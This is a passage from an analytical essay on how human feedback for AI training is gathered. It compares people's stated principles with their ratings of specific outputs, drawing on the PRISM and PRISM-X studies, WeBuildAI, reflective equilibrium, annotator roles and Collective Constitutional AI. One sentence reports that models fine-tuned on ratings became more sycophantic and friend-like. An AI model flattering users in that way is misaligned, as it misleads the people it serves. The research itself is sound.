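A stronger defence is that people judge clear differences in quality reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many of the comparisons used in RLHF probably involve such differences. Even in their harm data, 89% of annotators scored the two innocuous questions about executives' education within 15 points of each other. Most of the prompts in that dataset were borderline by design, so its overall inconsistency rate probably overstates the problem in ordinary feedback.

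But a response can be clearly good without being clearly better than another. The greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 was adequate, and people may have no basis for scoring such a reply precisely. For exchanges like that, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the response is acceptable. Whether a difference seems clear also depends on what the annotator knows. If the novelist gets one reply with the confident claim that agents never read past page five and another with the caveat that practices vary, someone who knows nothing about publishing may find the first clearly better.

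## Studies that collected both kinds of feedback from the same people

Some researchers have collected both kinds of feedback from the same people and checked whether those who call an attribute important also reward it more when judging specific outputs. Psychologists had worked out how to make this kind of comparison, and what can go wrong with it, long before people began rating AI outputs.

### Self-insight, policy capturing and the lens model

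Self-insight, in this research, is how well people know what influences their own judgements. Psychologists often measure it by policy capturing. They show someone many objects whose features vary, record her judgement of each, and use regression to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. They then ask her how much weight she thinks she gave each, and compare the two sets of weights.

The comparison is difficult because people don't always judge the features that a researcher can measure. In the lens model, associated with the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, a judge can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so she infers it from visible cues, perhaps a reply's length, headings or number of dates. She may accurately report that she values informative replies without knowing which cues make a reply seem informative to her.

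Chen and colleagues summarise this research, from Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1971 to Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of lens-model studies. The weights people reported only partly matched the weights estimated from their judgements, and how much self-insight people seemed to have depended on how researchers measured it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements. People explain a choice by drawing on a theory of what would sensibly have influenced them. Their explanation is right if the theory is, but it will miss any influence that isn't obvious. The woman choosing between replies to the novelist might say that she picked the gentle one because it was kind. That may be the true reason, but because it is plausible, she would probably also give it if the reply's length had swayed her. Johansson and colleagues later showed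 that people can even explain choices they didn't make.

Even someone who knows her own priorities may show a mismatch between reported and estimated weights if she applies those priorities inconsistently.

### Seven priorities and twelve features

Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison on PRISM. They analysed 29,347 responses to opening prompts, which 1,396 participants had rated in 7,978 conversations. They used the seven importance sliders whose attributes also appeared in the questions after each conversation.

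To measure each of the seven attributes in the responses, they designed a text proxy, a simple feature that a program can calculate from the words. They also added five features that the survey did not mention. The table gives the average importance participants assigned to each attribute and the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Attribute in the survey | Average importance (0–100) | Feature of the text | Change in rating (points) |
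|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of defects, such as a cut-off ending | +1.58 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Cautionary phrases, such as "seek professional advice" | +0.05 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
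| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |
| Not in the survey | – | Length | +5.56 |
| Not in the survey | – | Lists, headings and bold text | +1.93 |
| Not in the survey | – | Positive tone | +0.19 |
| Not in the survey | – | Praise or validation of the user | +0.09 |
| Not in the survey | – | Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

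All the estimates compare ratings that the same participant gave to different responses to the same prompt. Some people rate everything generously, and some prompts are easy to answer well, but either would raise all the scores in a conversation together, so neither affects these comparisons. The analysis also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

Length had the strongest association with ratings, though nobody had asked participants how much it mattered. The model and screen position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

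The weights also changed with the request. Length mattered more when the prompt was longer, and it added 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Refusals lost fewer points on controversial topics. A single slider can't record that a person wants a brief answer about train times and a long one about abortion.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

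The averages in the table don't show whether people who care more about factuality reward it more. To test that, the researchers let the weight on each feature vary with the participant's stated priority:

weight = β + γ × S

Here β is the weight for someone who places the attribute at the average of their own seven sliders. S is how many standard deviations above or below that average a person placed the attribute, so it can differ even among people who set every slider near the top. γ is how much the weight changes when S rises by 1, and it will be close to zero if people don't reward what they say they prioritise. For helpfulness γ was 0.69, so someone with an S of 1 would give similarity to the prompt a weight of about 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for someone with an S of 0.

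Across the seven text proxies, γ averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. On this measure, people's priorities barely predicted their ratings. Only helpfulness showed a clear match, and only when the analysis used the original slider scores instead of relative ones.

The researchers then repeated the test with two other measures. The first is a composite of all twelve text features, weighted by how well each one predicts what participants perceived. Length, for example, is weighted heavily for factuality. The second is how factual other participants, on average, found answers from the model that wrote the response, so it doesn't depend on the text of the response itself. The researchers estimated both measures on a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also corrected the averages for the possibility that people who value factuality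 tend to see more of it.

With all three measures in one statistical model, the results were as follows. The intervals allow for the uncertainty in building the measures.

| How the attribute was measured | Average γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One text proxy | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Composite of twelve text features | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

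People who gave factuality a high priority on the sliders gave somewhat higher ratings to models that other people found factual. The effect is modest, given that a participant's ratings within one conversation typically spanned 52 points.

General model quality does not seem to fully explain these results. It could play a role, since some models may be better overall and participants with certain priorities may be more sensitive to quality. The models' scores on the seven attributes were also highly correlated, at 0.92 on average. But when the researchers deliberately mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing people's priority for safety with the models' reputation for another attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of test. Removing general quality from the scores left a γ of 0.29, still clearly above zero.

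### Poor measurement or poor self-knowledge

The apparent mismatch between people's stated priorities and their choices more likely comes from the text proxies than from the people, though an analyst who had used only the proxies would probably have concluded that people don't know what they want from an AI. Suppose someone asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The reply "Sydney has been the capital of Australia since 1901" is false but scores high for numbers and capitalised words, while "No, the capital is a smaller, planned city inland" is true and scores zero. A participant who cares about facts and picks the second reply would appear to be acting against her own priorities.

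Chen and colleagues compared each proxy with what participants said they perceived. Only the proxies for fluency and viewpoint diversity showed a clear association, and those for factuality, helpfulness and safety showed almost none.

A weak proxy shrinks the estimate of any real effect. Suppose participants had perfect self-knowledge, so that γ would be 1 if the analyst could measure factuality exactly as they perceive it. If the proxy has a correlation of only 0.1 with that perception, then in the simplest case the analyst would find a γ of about 0.1. In a study of this size, that is hard to tell from the zero expected if participants had no self-knowledge.

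The results don't prove that measurement is the whole explanation. The scores for models average many people's perceptions, which removes much of the random error that affects a measure of a single response. The scores may do better because they are more reliable, rather than because they capture what participants meant by the words. They also describe only the answers people chose, since participants didn't judge the attributes of the answers they rejected. The composites might have settled the question, but they predicted people's perceptions poorly, and their γ was not reliably different from either of the others.

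A cleaner test would use responses that independent judges had already assessed for attributes such as factuality and safety. Participants would state how much they prioritize an attribute in general and a matching concrete property, then rate responses that varied in both. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

### Requests for shorter answers

PRISM participants could write open feedback after each conversation, and there they did reveal how much length mattered to them. The researchers searched this feedback with keyword rules and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

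Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating replies in their *other* conversations. If someone had asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations, each standard deviation of length would add an estimated 3 or so points less to her rating, a reduction of more than half the average weight of 5.56. The association held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about the weight they gave to length.

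A request for a shorter answer is concrete, comes after the person has seen some answers, and names the feature that the analyst measures. Any of the three could explain why it predicts better than a slider. The rules also found only about a fifth of the requests in a sample of the feedback that a person read, though the reader agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules had flagged.

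The reasons participants gave for particular choices fit what Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual also tended to rate it as factual (a standardised association of 0.55), but giving that reason was only weakly associated with the difference in length between the chosen answer and its rivals (0.045). Participants answered the similarly worded questions about reasons and ratings together after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from the questionnaire. Taken at face value, the results suggest that people can report their impression of an answer but not what produced it.

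### Predicting a person's next choice

A developer who wants to personalise a model needs to know whether any of this information helps predict which answer a given person will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations they had held back. A model with no information about the individual, using only the features of the responses and what people in general liked, ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much each addition changed this figure.

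| Added information | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Feedback about length and other concrete features, from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person had rated highly before | +0.13 |
| What the person had written about how an AI should behave | +0.06 |
| The person's own feature weights, estimated from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Importance sliders, applied to the text features | −0.23 |
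| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

For every 1,000 pairs, the best personal information would correct about one prediction, while a better model of what everyone likes would correct about eleven. Two of the gains were 0.13 points, but only the first had a confidence interval entirely above zero. With twelve comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

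People may still want different things. The weight given to length varied considerably between people. Relative to the spread of each person's ratings, it averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so length would hardly matter to someone one standard deviation below the average. But a participant typically had only six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that correlations this low are expected with so few conversations, even if people really do differ.

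A personalised system with hundreds of a user's ratings might therefore do better, but a few slider settings or a handful of ratings would probably not replace knowing what people generally like.

These results all come from one dataset of crowdworkers in short sessions with late-2023 models that were told to answer in 50 words or fewer. Length might matter less, or even count against a response, if answers could run to several pages. The researchers didn't vary the features experimentally, so a longer answer may have earned more points because it contained something useful that the twelve features missed. The study is also a working paper. The researchers wrote a plan before analysing the ratings but didn't register it publicly, and they added several important analyses afterwards, including the three-way comparison of measures and the coding of requests about length.

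### The same people two years later

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. It showed each participant what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave and asked whether the text still reflected their preferences. Of the participants, 92.0% agreed that it did, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Fewer than half edited the text when given the chance, and their edits were usually small.

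People's general statements therefore seem more stable than some of their ratings, although it is easier to agree with something one wrote earlier than to write the same thing again from scratch. A person could also hold a stable principle that is little help in predicting which answer she will choose.

To test which information helps, the researchers compared four versions of Llama, a family of language models from Meta:

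- a generic version, without further training;
- a version fine-tuned on ratings pooled from all PRISM participants;
- a version fine-tuned on the same ratings, but which also learned a short code for each individual;
- a version without further training that received a written profile of the individual in its instructions.

Participants talked to all four versions without knowing which was which. From the opening answers, they chose the individually tuned version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the generic version 22.0% and the version with the written profile 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the individually tuned version 5.78 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.33 points above it. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore came from everyone's ratings, and the participant's own ratings added only about 1.5 points. Gains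 from personal information were also small in the prediction tests, but here real people were judging new answers.

The poor result for written profiles is only weak evidence against stated preferences. Some participants' profiles contained only demographics, such as age and employment. Others also included a GPT-4o summary of what the participant had said they wanted and how they had rated past conversations. Answers based on demographics alone averaged 52, and those based on profiles with summaries averaged 59. The individually tuned version averaged 65, so the generic version must have averaged about 59 too. Demographics alone apparently made the answers worse, while the fuller profiles made little difference.

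The profiles also made answers shorter. Opening answers averaged 262 characters with a profile, 306 from the generic version and 355 from the two fine-tuned versions. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers controlled for length, the version with a profile was no longer significantly less likely than the generic one to be chosen or ranked first. The models were small by current standards and the researchers hadn't optimised the prompts, so a stronger model might make better use of the same profile.

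Fine-tuning on ratings made the models more specific, which participants liked, but also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded those traits too, and this held after the researchers controlled for response length.

Participants in PRISM-X also rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Neither judgement involved a principle, so the mismatch gives some idea of how closely any statement of priorities could be expected to match a person's choices. When researchers find a gap between principles and ratings, they should therefore compare it with the gap between ratings and rankings before attributing it to abstraction.

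### Written profiles as predictors of ratings

*Drift* (2025), which presents a method for personalising a model's answers as it generates them, uses PRISM only for qualitative comparison. One reason it gives, as a caution rather than a finding, is that the profiles participants wrote are not guaranteed to match the preferences they applied when rating. Researchers sometimes treat the two as the same.

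In a more direct test, *PRISM-X* gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, statement of how an AI should behave and description of their own values, then asked it to rank that participant's four conversations as the participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and 68.8% agreement between participants' own ratings and rankings. Some of this success may not have come from the profiles, because GPT-4o favoured longer and more specific answers much as people did. It also ranked the first conversation it was shown as the best in 33.8% of cases, and the last in only 15.0%.

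More judgements per person would help to show whether the problem lies in the profiles or in the short histories. Chen and colleagues compare their findings with LiteraryTaste, a 2025 dataset in which 60 readers described their reading tastes and then each chose one text from each of 100 pairs of short creative texts. Even with that many choices per reader, stated tastes were of limited use for modelling what readers chose. But reading tastes may be unusually hard to put into words, and 60 readers is a small sample.

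### Explicit rules against pairwise choices

People's general statements matched their choices much better in a project that asked for the statements in a more exact form. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that need it. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighbourhoods may receive less.

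Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each built two models of their own views. In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which recipient in each pair should get the donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago they had last received food. A program used these choices to estimate how much each factor mattered to the participant.

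In the second session, each participant wrote a scoring rule that set how many points an organisation should get for factors such as being close or serving a poor area, then tried the rule on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to update the first model.

Finally, participants judged 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with complete results, the models built from choices predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. The model built from choices did better for ten people, the rule did better for three, and the two tied for one. For one participant, the rule predicted 80% of the answers and the model built from choices predicted only 56%, not much better than chance.

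A rule that predicts 78% of its author's choices suggests considerable self-insight. Several differences from PRISM could explain why these participants did so well. They assigned points to the factors, which forced them to say how much of one they would trade for another. Travel time and poverty rates have definite values, so nobody had to guess what a term like "factual" meant. The pairs contained only those factors, so nothing comparable to response length could influence a choice unnoticed. And participants wrote their rules after making dozens of choices, when they had already seen the trade-offs.

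The test still favoured the models built from choices, because it consisted of more choices of the same kind. Many participants had also updated their choice-based model last, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Lee and colleagues studied 14 people, mostly white volunteers and non-profit staff, so they make no general claim about which method is more accurate.

After seeing both models as graphs without labels and going through the pairs on which they disagreed, participants also said which model represented them better. Ten of the 15 who finished chose the model built from their choices. Some thought it balanced the factors more subtly than their own rule. Four of the five who chose their rule said it did better at including the factors they cared about and leaving out those they didn't. For example, a model built from choices might give more points to larger organisations even though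 the participant didn't think size should count.

The two tasks seem to have made people think differently. Many found the pairwise choices emotional because the pairs reminded them of real organisations, while one volunteer called writing rules "robotic". But the same volunteer had noticed that he favoured small organisations in some pairs and large ones in others. Writing a rule made him decide that size shouldn't matter, and he used the next set of pairs to check whether he could stick to that decision.

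The fifth person who chose his rule worked for a shelter and food pantry. The model built from his choices predicted 90% of his answers, and his rule predicted 76%. He rejected the model because he didn't trust his own pairwise answers and believed that policy should come from principles rather than from case-by-case decisions.

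## Which judgement should give way when the two conflict

The shelter worker in Pittsburgh trusted his rule over his choices when the two conflicted, though most people in that project did the opposite. A developer with conflicting answers from thousands of people needs a reason to prefer either their principles or their judgements of specific outputs, and collecting more answers won't provide that reason.

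Suppose a man votes for the principle "An AI should never take sides in politics." A week later he rates two replies to a user who asked whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. One reply sets out the arguments for and against, but he prefers the other, which says yes and explains why. He meant both answers, so the conflict isn't the result of a careless click. Training a model on his principle would push it to stay neutral about the charge, but training it on his choice would push it to recommend the charge.

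### The case for the principle

A chatbot answers millions of people who disagree about politics, so they arguably ought to be able to see what governs its answers and object to it. They can read a principle such as "never take sides in politics" and debate it before a developer uses it, but the fact that one man liked one reply about traffic gives them little to debate.

Principles also help a developer treat like cases alike. A researcher could ask the man to choose between the balanced reply and an equally good reply that opposes the charge. If he picked the balanced reply, his earlier choice would suggest that he supports the charge, not that he wants an AI to take sides. The developer should then follow the principle, because the man would be making an exception only for opinions he shares.

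A further argument, though weaker than it looks, is that principles filter out momentary reactions. Rawls wanted moral reasoning to start from considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make these when they are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. If the man cycles to work, he may gain from the charge, but his vote on the principle brought him no obvious benefit. However, he could have a stake in the principle too, for instance if he expects a neutral AI to help his party. He was also better informed when he rated the replies, because he could see what taking sides looked like.

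The main objection is that people may endorse the same words and mean different things. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making a constitution. But somebody has to settle later what the phrase means. Two supporters of "never take sides" could disagree about whether a chatbot takes sides when it says who won the 2020 US election.

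Sometimes only the wording of the principle needs to change. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people should interpret a practice in light of the value behind it. Courtesy, for example, can require opposite behaviour in different settings. The man may want neutrality because he doesn't want a technology company to sway elections. A reply that openly answers a question about a road charge breaks the wording of his principle, but perhaps not the value behind it.

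Agreement on a principle can also be more substantive than the objection implies. Sunstein's lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles. "Never take sides in politics" is an intermediate principle. One person may support it because they care about fairness between parties and another because they distrust technology companies, yet both may want the same behaviour in most conversations.

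### The case for the particular choice

The opposite argument is that the man read both replies in full, but could only imagine what his principle would require. If the principle rules out a reply that he approves of after reading it, he may have failed to foresee such a reply when he voted. Sunstein makes a similar argument about law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* summarises his view as being that convictions about particular cases deserve priority over general theories, and that once those convictions fit together, they may be the only test of truth that law has.

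The argument assumes that people are surer of their judgements about particular outputs than of their principles. This isn't always true, since ratings in PRISM are unstable and people hold some protected values firmly. Being sure also doesn't make someone right. The assumption is most plausible when one reply is clearly better and the person understands the subject.

Another advantage of particular judgements, which doesn't depend on certainty, is that people can agree on them without agreeing on the reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how the parties to a legal dispute settle on a result and a narrow explanation for it, and leave the deeper principles open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. An economist might prefer the reply that recommends the charge because it reports the evidence, and a resident might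 prefer it because it answers the question. They could choose the same reply without agreeing on a principle about political speech. Sunstein sees such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

Moral particularists go further and hold that a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for it in another, so no list of principles can determine the right answer in advance. Taking sides might be a fault in a reply about a road charge and a merit in a reply about whether slavery should return. On this view, the man's principle was only a rough summary of cases he had in mind, and it should give way whenever a new case doesn't fit.

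One objection is that particular judgements change with irrelevant details. In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and framing of moral cases affected even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The philosopher Peter Singer makes a related point about the trolley problem, in which people react more strongly to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to killing someone by diverting it. Singer attributes this to emotions that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and he sees no moral significance in that history. Similarly, a moving story about a child with asthma might win the man over to the reply that backs the charge. But general questions are sensitive to wording too, so this objection favours the principle only if wording affects it less than it affects the particular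 judgement.

Deciding how to handle the next request is harder. Suppose another user asks whether the city should cap rents. Like the road-charge question, this is a request for a view on local policy, but the available evidence is different and so are the people who would pay. The man's choice doesn't show which of these features mattered. Any two cases are alike in many ways and different in many others, so reasoning from one to another requires some theory of which similarities are relevant.

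Sunstein answers that general principles constrain people even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes relied on the public welfare, a principle so broad that it could justify almost anything, and didn't test it against the narrower principles that explained comparable cases. But in later work Sunstein accepted that people need some general principle to choose between analogies and have to decide which one is "actually better". Caputo points out that this is hard to reconcile with a method meant to avoid disputes about deep principles.

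### Adjusting both

Many moral philosophers think neither kind of judgement should always give way. They adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, before it had a name, in a discussion of logic. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* says he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit our judgements about particular inferences.

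Rawls named the method and applied it to justice. He distinguished a narrow version, which fits principles to a person's initial judgements with only minor changes, from the wide version that he and Norman Daniels defended. In the wide version, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories in fields such as psychology, and any belief may change. Rawls also allowed considered judgements to be general, so one of the man's firm convictions can be that an AI should never take sides in politics. Under this method, his verdict on the two replies doesn't automatically outrank that conviction.

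He might first ask whether he rated the replies in a hurry, or liked one only because he agreed with it. If he still preferred that reply, he could look for a principle that allows it, such as "An AI should not volunteer political opinions, but may give one when a user asks." He could then test this principle on a case where a user asks which party to vote for. If he disliked every reply that named a party, he would have to narrow the exception to questions about a single policy. He might also learn that advice from one widely used chatbot can move many voters in the same direction, which could persuade him to return to strict neutrality and give up his original choice.

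To prevent circular reasoning, Daniels adds that a background theory should have some support apart from the judgement it is meant to defend. The man couldn't defend his choice by claiming that chatbots don't influence voters if he believed this only because he had liked the reply.

Critics object that the method may only make a person's prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the beliefs people start with are credible, however confidently they hold them. If the man supports the charge because he despises suburban commuters, he might find principles and theories that fit this attitude and end up with views that are consistent but still prejudiced.

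Defenders reply that this describes the narrow version better than the wide one, in which he would have to confront opposing arguments and what psychologists know about bias. They concede that someone with a fixed commitment to a terrible view might keep it to the end, but argue that a scientist with a fixed belief in creationism might also follow the usual procedures and reach absurd results without discrediting science. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that since nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, we have little choice but to rely on some kind of human judgement. These replies show that the method is better than leaving one's first reactions unexamined, but not that it will correct a person who is unwilling to change his mind.

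Some philosophers call reflective equilibrium empty because it can absorb almost any criticism as one more argument to consider. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer the related charge of vagueness with a formal model of a person's commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge of emptiness but notes that the method does forbid people to treat any class of judgements as justified in advance, or to leave out any class of considered judgements. A developer who used it therefore couldn't adopt a blanket policy of following either principles or choices about specific outputs.

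However, the method was designed for one person thinking at length, and few annotators have time for that. Two careful people may also reach different results, and Scanlon accepts that both may be equally justified. Philosophers can tolerate this, but it is awkward for a developer who has to train one model for everybody.

### Rules and precedents

Courts have long revised general rules in light of particular decisions, and decisions in light of rules, and they do this in public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* therefore compares principles for an AI with legal rules, and judged examples with precedents. Hart observed that a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" has a clear core and a vague edge, where judges have to make a fresh choice. Telling a user which candidate to vote for is in the core of "taking sides in politics". Recommending a road charge may be at the edge, in which case the man's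 choice needn't contradict his principle and could help define it.

Dworkin's ideal judge would resolve the conflict by first discarding interpretations that don't fit most of the important precedents, then choosing the remaining one that gives the whole body of law its best moral justification. "Never volunteer a political opinion" and "never recommend a party or candidate" might both fit the man's past choices. A developer following Dworkin would pick the one that better served the reasons for wanting neutrality. A developer following Sunstein would compare the road charge with requests that people had already judged, and adopt only as much principle as the comparison needed.

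Caputo argues that principles and examples need each other, because examples give principles their content and principles show what examples have in common. He suggests having people choose or write principles, having a model generate difficult cases from them, and then having people decide those cases and explain why, so that their decisions illustrate the principles. Cases involving several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they still picked the same outcome, the developer could train on that incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo would also rank some principles above others to settle conflicts between them. Conitzer and colleagues sketch an alternative that treats the principles as voters, each ranking the possible responses. Neutrality could then be outvoted by other principles, such as helpfulness, and a principle that forbids something outright would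 count as only one vote against it. Both proposals still need testing.

The comparison with courts has limits. A judge publishes reasons that identify which facts mattered, while the man only clicked on a reply. Legal training doesn't remove the conflict, since judges in the experiments also answered general and particular questions differently. A judge also has recognised authority to say whether an awkward precedent narrows a rule or was a mistake. In AI training, it is often unclear whether the developer or the people giving feedback have that authority.

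### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or hold some authority over how the system behaves. These roles lead to different ways of handling a conflict between a principle and a response, though Coyne doesn't discuss such conflicts.

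| Role | What the man's two answers are | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Attempts to answer as the developer would | Keep whichever it agrees with, or neither |
| Evidence about a fact | Reports from someone who may or may not know | Follow the answer more likely to be correct |
| Evidence about a community | Two measurements of one member's opinion | Estimate how common each view is, without declaring either answer wrong |
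| Authority | Contributions to a representative group's decision | Accept the group's decision, even if it disagrees |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labellers using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements. If the man worked on such a project and company policy required neutrality, his choice would be an error.

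Under the authority model, the man has no power as an individual. Coyne argues that annotators can acquire authority only as a random or representative group, and that the developer probably has to consent to it. Most of the group may still endorse neutrality while most prefer the reply that recommends the charge. In that case, it matters what they thought they were deciding. Coyne allows that people can exercise authority even by answering a simple question about which output they prefer, but wording such as "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" makes that role clearer. If members knew that their vote on the principle would govern the model, but thought that in the other vote they were only picking a reply they liked, the principle has the stronger claim. If they understood both votes as decisions, the developer should ask them to resolve the conflict.

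Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each kind of question. Developers may decide matters of style themselves, but they need evidence about community standards to judge offensiveness and evidence about facts to judge the accuracy of a medicine dose. He assigns political controversy to the authority model, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The election example is debatable because, although a representative group could legitimately decide whether the chatbot answers, its vote couldn't change who won.

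He also warns against combining extension with authority. A company can't coherently recruit people to represent the public and then remove or overrule those who disagree with it. If it did this and advertised the result as the public's decision, it would appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control.

### Correcting people's answers

A developer can also change the outcome less visibly, by correcting the answers before counting them. Conitzer and colleagues note that people asked about moral decisions don't always have clear and consistent preferences. In a study of kidney allocation, for example, people could become indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. Correcting for such effects seems to require a model in which people have "true" values that the effects hide. Conitzer and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether those values correspond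 to anything real, whether the correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

The man's case shows how easily this abuse could happen. A developer that wanted a neutral model could dismiss his choice as a bias towards longer replies or towards opinions he shares. A developer that wanted an opinionated model could dismiss his vote as a habit of agreeing with statements. Researchers have documented all these biases, so either developer could cite good evidence for the result it already preferred.

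One kind of correction can be defended without assuming that people have hidden true values. Some critics of reflective equilibrium call judgements unreliable when they vary with factors that the people making them consider irrelevant. By that standard, the developer could discount any effect of the order in which the replies appeared, because the man would almost certainly agree that order shouldn't matter. It would have less reason to discount the effect of the reply's directness, since he might say he wanted a clear recommendation. Asking him is an imperfect test, because people can invent reasons for their choices afterwards, but it prevents the developer from deciding alone what counts as a bias.

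How much correction is acceptable also depends on the annotator's role. If he extends the developer's judgement, correcting him only makes him a better stand-in for the developer. If he provides evidence, a correction is justified when it makes the estimate more accurate, and the developer should try to check that independently. If he is part of a group with authority, correcting his answer means overruling him, unless the group accepted the correction method beforehand. In that case the developer should settle on the method before seeing which side it helps, and publish the results with and without it.

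## Public exercises that asked for principles, ratings or judgements on cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic had people write and vote on principles, and OpenAI had them rank responses. Other projects have asked what matters in a particular situation, or have let groups revise a policy while deciding cases. Few of these exercises tried two formats with the same people and topics, so if two exercises disagree, the reason may be who took part, what they discussed or which organisation was asking, rather than the format.

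### Voting on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, and told them the results would become rules for training a chatbot. After problems with the data in a pilot, they screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, so the sample represents Americans who had at least heard of the technology.

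Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful" and did not judge anything a model had written. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, which Buyl and colleagues later used to analyse annotators' choices. In pilots without such examples, participants had often been confused about what to write. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

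The researchers then cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution couldn't achieve. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Readers therefore can't tell from the final list whether participants cared a great deal about that idea.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers didn't simply count votes. Software grouped participants who had voted alike, which produced two opinion groups, and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

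score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 60% of B support has 83% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement that 86% of each group supports has 86% support overall and scores 0.74. Multiplying the two probabilities prevents a statement that the smaller group dislikes from getting a high score.

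The researchers kept the statements scoring above 0.723, roughly the score a statement gets when 85% of each group agrees. They chose that threshold because it gave the public's list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models, and they wanted training to work equally well with both lists. A different threshold would have been as defensible, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true reference point for choosing one.

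Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". But someone can want an AI to be respectful without wanting the most respectful response every time. If both replies to the novelist with the weak chapter are respectful enough, her vote gives no reason to choose one over the other, but the reworded principle still favours the gentler one.

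### Agreement on the list

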